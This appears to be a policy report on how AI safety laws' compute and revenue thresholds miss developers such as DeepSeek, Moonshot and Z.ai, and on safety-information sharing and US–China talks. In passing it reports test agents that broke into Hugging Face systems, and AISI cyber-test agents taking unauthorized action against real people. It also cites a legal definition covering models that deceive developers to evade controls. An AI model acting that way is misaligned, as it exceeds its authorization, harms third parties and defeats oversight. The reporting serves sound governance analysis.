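There may be more room for a narrower agreement. Several of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though they doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement. Graylin thinks China would be more open to cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI than to proposals about losing control of it.

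Moonshot has promised not to publish weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber ability. That limit is too loose while the frontier is moving fast, but it would become stricter if the leading labs slowed the frontier under a pact. The promise could therefore help in a way Moonshot may not have intended, although it covers only cyber ability and published weights, and nobody can enforce it.

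A developer that has never signed a safety commitment can still loosen the leading labs' commitments by building a strong model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a step that would not slow developers down. Each developer would say publicly who inside the organization can stop a model, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. The questions would be the same for a laboratory in California and a research institute in Beijing. A small lab could answer them in an afternoon, and Z.ai could have used its answers to explain who decided that two weeks were enough.

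## Do laws catch developers that have promised nothing?

Laws mostly do not catch these developers. A law can bind a developer that never signed a safety commitment, but only if the developer fits the law's definitions. The main European and American laws identify frontier developers by how much compute they use for training, and the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, was well below every threshold.

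### How a law decides whom it covers

A threshold sets a value for one quantity and puts extra duties on everyone above it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, divides the possible quantities into four types.

| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue, number of staff | Before training | Auditors, tax officials |
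| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, roughly | Companies that run the data centers |
| The model's abilities | Score on a hacking test | After training | Anyone with access who repeats the test |
| The model's impact | Number of business users | After release | Hard to check for open-weight models |

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which developers a law covers, because a developer can estimate it in advance and prepare. If a developer learns only after release that a law covers it, rules about how it should have handled its training data come too late. But outsiders cannot easily check compute, and a secretive developer may decide that it is below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

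A law also applies only to developers or models with some connection to its jurisdiction. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### The European and American thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its developer then has additional duties. This rule is in force.

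California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same number (DLA Piper, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). A developer above the threshold has some duties whatever its size, and more if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

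| Duty under SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Also above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
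| Tell the state regularly about risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A startup with a very powerful model and little revenue would therefore have to list the languages the model supports, but it would not have to say whether it had tested if the model could help someone develop biological weapons.

New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. An early text from the New York State Senate covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as any model distilled from one of them. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the legislature first defined large developers by their spending on compute because most AI developers do not yet have much revenue. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier article entirely and uses the $500 million revenue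 test instead. Morrison Foerster finds that both of its thresholds now match California's. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

Congress could still override parts of these state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that two members of the House released in June. The bill would replace certain state AI laws with federal rules that include mandatory outside audits, but its sponsors had not introduced it.

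### DeepSeek-V3 against the thresholds

With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's additional training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's, so counting it would raise the total only to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Because that is still below both thresholds, the revenue test would not have applied.

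Other models from outside developers look much the same. The table uses the estimates for pre-training given earlier.

| Model | Operations | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 21% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6.3% |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 6.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180% | 18% |

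Only Kimi K3 is above the EU's training-compute threshold. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, but anything over 16 trillion tokens would have put the model above the threshold, and Moonshot had already used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller K2.

Three months before California's governor signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues warned that tests based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players", and gave DeepSeek as their example. They also advised against using training compute alone, and suggested it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. SB 53 cites the report approvingly, but its first test uses only compute and its second uses company size.

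The omission was deliberate. The law's stated aim is to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to the law, models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and more legislation may be needed at that point. Within a year of the law's signing, GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits, which suggests that this point has already been reached for cyberattacks.

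The EU can apply its stricter rules to a model that falls below its compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues explain that regulators can also consider a model's parameter count, test results and reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a dangerous model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria. The EU could have put DeepSeek under the stricter rules despite V3's low compute, but only after someone had noticed the model.

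### A trading firm, a university and an orchestration company

Ubiquant used millions of chip-hours to train IQuest-Coder. At V3's efficiency, it takes about 8 million chip-hours to reach the EU's compute threshold and about 81 million to reach California's, so Ubiquant was probably below the EU's threshold and almost certainly below California's. IQuest-Coder might also fall outside California's SB 53 because it specializes in code, and the law covers only models "designed for generality of output".

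A larger trading firm could cross both thresholds. If XTX Markets' 25,000 GPUs performed as well as DeepSeek's chips and were used for nothing else, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 135 days. But SB 53 requires the public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. A firm that kept the model for its own trading would have to report serious incidents, but until one occurred, it would not have to disclose that the model existed.

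It would owe more in years when its revenue passed $500 million. With the common fee of 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains, an $8 billion fund earns

$80 million + 20% × gains.

The firm passes $500 million when its investments rise by more than about 26 percent in a year. After such a year, it would need a safety framework and would have to tell the state about internal risks. Those requirements would no longer apply after a weaker year, even if the model had not changed.

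Universities also fall outside these laws mainly because they use too little compute. MBZUAI's K2-Horizon used about a fifth of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California does not. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so it would fall into California's heavier tier if it ever trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues also warned about this opposite error, in which a test of company size can cover a large organization that has only a small AI project.

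A university lab could download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and then train it further, as s1 did with Alibaba's Qwen. The result would be a frontier model under SB 53, because the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so on the plainest reading the lab has no duties. The same reading would let a company with bad intentions remove the model's safeguards and publish the result. The law would probably not cover Evo 2 at any scale, because a model that reads and writes only DNA is hardly general-purpose.

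Sakana AI's Fugu mostly sends work to other companies' models, so its own training need not take much compute. The suppliers may have to report on the models they sell to Sakana, but nobody has to assess what those models can do together. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU Act nor Biden's order imposed any duty based on the compute a model uses after training. In its example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once takes perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The numbers are illustrative, but Fugu likewise gains ability from compute used after training.

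### Models from the leading labs can fall below the line too

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user quoting the article adds that the figure includes post-training.

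Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement, but the company had little to gain by inventing it, since the statement supports stricter rules for Anthropic itself. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov infers that training Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, and the company's framework must cover those models, but Anthropic could release its other models without the required reports. An outside developer with only smaller models has no duties under SB 53.

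Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He presumably meant the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. Even with a lower threshold, the law might not have required a report. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or damage on a very large scale. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not when a test was designed to provoke the deception.

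### Weights published abroad

Suppose a Beijing company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and posts the weights online, and a New York bank runs them on its own computers. The developer may well have duties in New York, because someone is operating the model there. New York State would still have to enforce those duties against a company that might have no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

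American law would have more influence over a developer that sold access to American customers, because the developer could lose those customers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs increasingly depend on foreign customers, so Moonshot and Z.ai have some reason to comply with foreign rules. A state institute in Abu Dhabi that gives its model away has much less reason to comply.

No court can recall copies of a model after its release. A country could bar domestic websites and cloud companies from offering the model. This would make it less convenient to use, but a determined attacker could download it elsewhere, and defenders like Hugging Face would lose access too. A foreign government can do the most before the release, when it can offer to test the model or ask for a delay.

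### China's rules for its own developers

The Chinese government has direct power over these companies, which foreign regulators lack. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They set no compute or revenue threshold, so DeepSeek and a ten-person startup must go through the same registration and security assessment as Alibaba.

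The rules miss models that a trading firm keeps private, but they also spare a university that is only doing research. Among the developers they cover, small companies bear a heavier burden for their size because they must prepare much the same documents as large ones. Because the assessments concentrate on political content, a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

The export controls on AI hacking tools that China proposed in the autumn of 2026 would depend on what a tool can do, so a model from a hedge fund would face the same control as one from Tencent. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, China could stop a developer there from releasing a dangerous model, which no American or European regulator could do. But export controls serve the government that writes them, and China could also use the rules to keep a useful defensive tool from its rivals. The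 rules would not necessarily make models safer for people in China.

### Lower or moving thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the training-compute threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

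A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Kimi K3 but not DeepSeek-V3 or, probably, GLM-5. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ would cover all three. But any threshold that covers V3 also covers Apertus, a much weaker model that took more compute to train. The Swiss universities that built Apertus would then bear the full burden of frontier regulation for a model used mainly for jobs like translation, while a more efficient developer could still stay below the threshold.

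Legislators could instead revise the line regularly. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but only the legislature can adopt them. It is not obvious whether legislators should raise the line, because a fixed one covers more and more models as the largest training runs grow, or lower it, because better methods let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ operations, which is right at California's line, and another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10²⁵.

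### Rules for whole companies

In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers that train models above its lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria every year.

The spending test is an improvement on revenue alone. DeepSeek gives its weights away and charges very little, but it raised about $23 billion in 2026 and could easily spend $1 billion a year. It is less clear whether Moonshot would qualify, because its research spending is not public and its recurring revenue was only a little over $100 million in the spring. A university or a small startup would almost never qualify, so this remedy burdens them least. The test also would not have covered DeepSeek in 2024, if SemiAnalysis was right that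 its servers cost $1.6 billion in total and it had bought them over several years.

Company-level rules do solve the problem that Kaplan's figures show. If a law applied to all of a covered company's advanced models, Anthropic would have to report on a strong Claude model even if it fell below a compute threshold.

### Testing what a model can do

The most direct remedy is to regulate models by their dangerous abilities. A rule for any model that can write complete browser exploits would have covered GLM-5.3 in August 2026, regardless of how much Z.ai had spent on it. Anthropic's framework says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

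The test has to measure the finished model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike because they share a base model.

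Experts disagree about which capability tests to trust, and the results arrive only after training. The larger problem is that someone must require developers to run the tests. A developer that never tests its model for hacking skills will not discover that the model has passed the limit.

A low compute threshold would work well for this purpose, similar to the filter that Bommasani and colleagues suggest. A government could require a short set of tests for any general-purpose model above, say, 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and apply the full rules only to models with dangerous results. Apertus would have to be tested, but the full rules probably wouldn't apply to it. Running the tests would be cheap, but building something like UK AISI's simulated network is far beyond most university labs, so a safety institute would have to supply it. The filter would still miss developers that start from someone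 else's model unless the original training counted toward their total.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

Governments can also regulate the companies that run models for others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered compute providers and auditors. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

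This approach is promising for the largest open-weight models. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 need a host, and many hosts are in countries whose governments cannot enforce their laws against Moonshot. A host could screen out requests for help with cyberattacks even if the developer had no safeguards. Ansari finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible controls is already in commercial use. But none of them would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself, and people can run smaller models at home. Monitoring every request would also intrude much more on users' privacy than monitoring a few large training runs.

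Small developers would have little new paperwork, though they would have to identify themselves when renting chips and might pay more for them. Public institutions that run models for others would have more. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, for example, could have to check researchers' identities and screen their requests with far fewer staff than Amazon, unless the law exempted academic hosts or let them share a screening service.

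## Does safety information pass to and from these developers?

These developers can read whatever safety institutes and other companies publish, but they get few private warnings. Most do not let a government test their models before release, and most have no duty under American law to report incidents. Governments have only begun to warn each other about dangerous models.

### The channels and their members

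The main private channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit formed in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures.

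OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. UK AISI has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and with the startup ElevenLabs on voice systems.

China's nearest equivalent to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not.

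In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| Channel | What it carries | Outside developers known to take part | What keeps others out |
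|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Private warnings and methods | Amazon, Microsoft | Cost, choice or admission rules |
| CAISI agreements | Models for testing | Microsoft | Voluntary, and politically difficult for Chinese companies |
| UK AISI partnerships | Models and joint research | Microsoft, ElevenLabs | AISI arranges them one at a time |
| US framework of June 2026 | Models, up to 30 days before release | None publicly known | Voluntary, with a classified threshold |
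| International network of safety institutes | Testing methods | None | Only governments can join |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | Microsoft | Voluntary |
| CnAISDA | Chinese expertise | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory | It consists of research bodies, not companies |

Only the international network clearly bars developers. At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum invited organizations that build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, so Mistral could presumably apply. But taking part is expensive. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A ten-person laboratory has no such lawyers. Cost and nationality cannot explain every absence, though, because xAI is rich and American and is not a member either.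 It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai ever tried to join.

### What reaches outside developers

Some of what the Forum's members share would be of little use to a developer that publishes its weights. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It also worked with the company on a classifier, a program that flags dangerous nuclear questions. Other companies can learn the method through the Forum, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

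Advice about training data is more useful to these developers, and some of it is public. On October 26, 2026, UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training could sometimes undo it. These findings matter to the Arc Institute, which left some viruses out of Evo 2's training data, and to Moonshot, which left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's.

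Developers may not act on published advice. In October 2025 AISI explained why it reads the full records of what a model did during a test. Less than three months later, IQuestLab announced an inflated score for IQuest-Coder, apparently without closely reading its own test records.

Forum members seem to keep their promises better than other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies, none of them Chinese, on pledges they had made since 2023, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The six Forum members ranked highest, each scoring at least 60 percent, while the average for all 16 was 53 percent. But two of the 30 indicators concerned forums for sharing information, which gave members an advantage. The evidence also predates the sharing agreement, so it cannot show that the agreement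 improved any company's conduct.

### Access before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process in which security agencies and CAISI test models for advanced cyber skills. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify. This suits companies that already work with the agencies, but a newcomer cannot look up the threshold and might not realize that its model qualifies unless it asks or an official notices the model.

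A Chinese developer would be giving an unreleased model to the security agencies of a rival country. It might also face legal trouble at home. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were considering making leaks of the country's AI model technology an offense under the National Security Law (cited in RANE, 2026). If they do, a developer might need official permission to show a model to foreign testers.

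Developers without an agreement can still read published evaluations, which can partly replace private ones. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication while the government implemented the order. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and the joint results on K3 two weeks later, so either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models.

Incident reports usually go only from a company to an authority, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. American state laws require them only from developers above a compute threshold that most outside developers have not reached. In China, regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan quoted in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Chinese officials may therefore learn of incidents that nobody reports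 to foreign governments.

Voluntary public reports can carry safety information to everyone. During one of UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI published a report of the incident and later described how it had made its test systems more secure. A university that runs similar tests could use those reports to avoid the same mistake.

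### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best-documented case of safety institutes testing an outside developer's model before its weights were public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Moonshot launches K3, with the weights and technical report to follow |
| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI publish preliminary cyber results |
| July 27 | Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights |
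| August 12 | The institutes update their results page |
| Late November | UK AISI's blog lists no fuller assessment of K3 |

The testers did not have the technical report, which Moonshot had promised for later, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. UK AISI and CAISI explained only that K3's hosting had limited them to selected cyber tests. They may not have wanted to send more private test material through servers they did not control. Capacity may also have been a problem, because the service was struggling to meet demand and their ten attempts on the simulated company network could have used up to 100 million tokens each.

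There is no public sign that Moonshot cooperated. The institutes did not mention any help from the company, and they could have bought access like other customers. They tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. They tested K3 with its safeguards on, so they did not need Moonshot to switch them off.

A week was long enough to find that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. But the tests were small. K3 produced no complete exploit in 41 tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still do that badly about one time in 20:

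0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05

The testers in the joint assessment had a week and no access to the weights, so they could not run the most relevant test for an open release, which is to train the model further on hacking and then measure its hacking ability again. Anyone who downloads the weights can do this. The assessment also left out biology and chemistry.

CAISI's fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days. To finish a similar one of K3 by July 27, CAISI would have needed the weights by July 5, eleven days before the launch. UK AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests only after the release. The results could then help defenders prepare, but it would be too late to keep the weights private.

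Moonshot could have postponed the release in the four days after the preliminary results, but it went ahead. TechInformed later reported that the weights and the technical report were out. Tech Policy Press concludes that Chinese officials did not see K3's open release as an unacceptable risk. The results may have influenced Moonshot's decision to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but the export controls that China was preparing may have done so too.

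### China tests its own models, mostly without naming them

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the Chinese industry commitments, also tests models. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu and two models from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but kept most of its results anonymous.

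A bank that used one of the 15 models and knew only these totals would face a 2 in 15 chance, about 13 percent, that its model was high-risk. If the model came from DeepSeek, the bank could not tell whether both, one or neither of DeepSeek's models was high-risk. The bank would have no reason to switch models, and DeepSeek would have little commercial reason to improve a high-risk one.

Anonymity also makes results harder to check. CAICT reported that the rate of harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. That could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or a much more serious one from 20 to 60, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without knowing the model. Researchers at Peking University did name DeepSeek's R1 when they found that a short phrase about paths in a tree could make it reason endlessly. Anyone who ran R1 could check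 this and limit the length of its answers.

CAICT may need to keep companies anonymous to persuade them to take part. It recruits them through an industry alliance, and a company that feared a public "high risk" label might refuse. Developers presumably learn their own grades, so they can still fix their models when the results are private. CAICT could keep this benefit by giving each company 90 days to fix a model before publishing its name and grade.

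For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited companies to register and said it would issue certificates and publicize the results. Customers would learn more this way, but companies that expected to do badly could choose not to register.

Foreign safety institutes miss useful information too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If foreign institutes had known the models' names, they could have decided which developers to contact before models like GLM-5.3 appeared.

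### Why companies and governments hold back

Every developer has commercial reasons to withhold some safety information. A warning about a new capability can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a list of jailbreaks shows competitors where a product is weak. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protections for companies that share such information.

Competition law adds to their caution. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for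 one.

The suit concerns the pace of development, which affects what customers can buy. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak carries much less legal risk. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance for AI would help small developers most, because they cannot afford a year of legal work to find out what they can legally share. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

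Export controls are a more serious obstacle for Chinese developers. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of AI, the state institute behind WuDao, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. The academy also belongs to CnAISDA, so even a meeting between safety bodies could be awkward. However, American export rules generally do not apply to published information, so a company can post a testing method online even if its lawyers would not let it send the method privately to Beijing.

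The distillation allegations have made private exchanges even harder. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a White House memo about "industrial-scale" copying among the disputes that preceded the May summit. Asia Society describes suspicion on both sides. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, but officials in Washington can see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Officials in Beijing see American labs' work with the US government as evidence that the labs are becoming part of the national security state.

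Some information is also dangerous in itself. A working prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model. If each member of a sharing group had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a year, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 percent for six members

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent for thirty members.

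The 2 percent figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a larger group should not share everything. The Forum could tell all developers that a type of attack exists and how to test for it, but give the exact prompt only to those whose models are vulnerable.

### A shared minimum and a contact point

The easiest improvement would be a short public guide to safety methods for any developer. It could explain how to test for hacking and biological risks, filter training data, check test records for cheating, and stage the release of weights. Publishing it would avoid most of the problems with competition law and export controls. In October 2026 UK AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and said it would develop them with industry and others. Including a university and a developer of open-weight models in that work would help make the methods usable without a large staff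 or a closed model.

A public minimum could not include urgent warnings or the most hazardous details. A safety institute could handle those through a contact point open to any developer. A small lab could call it for advice about a worrying test result, and a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in the lab's model could report it there. The contact point would also reduce the number of agreements to negotiate. Twenty developers would need 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2) if each made one with every other, but only 20 if each made one with the institute.

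The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which could pass safety information to and from developers in the United States. Chinese companies would probably prefer a contact in China, and CnAISDA could pass messages to them even though it does not test models.

Companies that host copies of an open-weight model need safety warnings as much as its developer does. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an expert who expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3 after its release. A contact point would need a list of such hosts, because they could block a dangerous use on their own computers within hours.

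### The US–China talks

An alert from one government to another could reach developers that belong to no information-sharing group, but the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Asia Society puts more of the blame on both governments, because diplomats and security officials led the talks and the bodies able to test models had no authority to make agreements.

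In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue, which would end what Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) calls a two-year freeze. On September 26, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Ahead of the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

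At that summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions that week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

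In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends keeping the dialogue narrow while applying maximum pressure through export controls. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also warns that trust is low and says earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances. Lawfare supports the chip controls but sees room for cooperation on open-weight models, because neither government will want everyone to have a powerful hacking tool. An alert channel is compatible with all of these views because it doesn't require either side to give up chips or reveal how it trains its models.

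Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss first, because neither government wants others to obtain such weapons. This has some support on the Chinese side, where the AI regulator has flagged risks from AI in biology, according to a September headline in Concordia AI's newsletter. Cyber risks are more sensitive, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing technology. But they are also more urgent, because the most dangerous skill that testers have confirmed so far in an outside developer's model is GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits.

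Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". That wording doesn't make clear whether Kimi K3 would count as a Chinese or an American model if a company in Texas downloaded it, trained it further and lost control of it. The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing that whichever learns of a serious incident first will report it, wherever the model came from.

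A bilateral channel would still leave out Mistral, the Swiss universities and the institutes in Abu Dhabi. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, which could include more countries. But Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the organization as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over global AI norms, so the United States is unlikely to send its warnings there.
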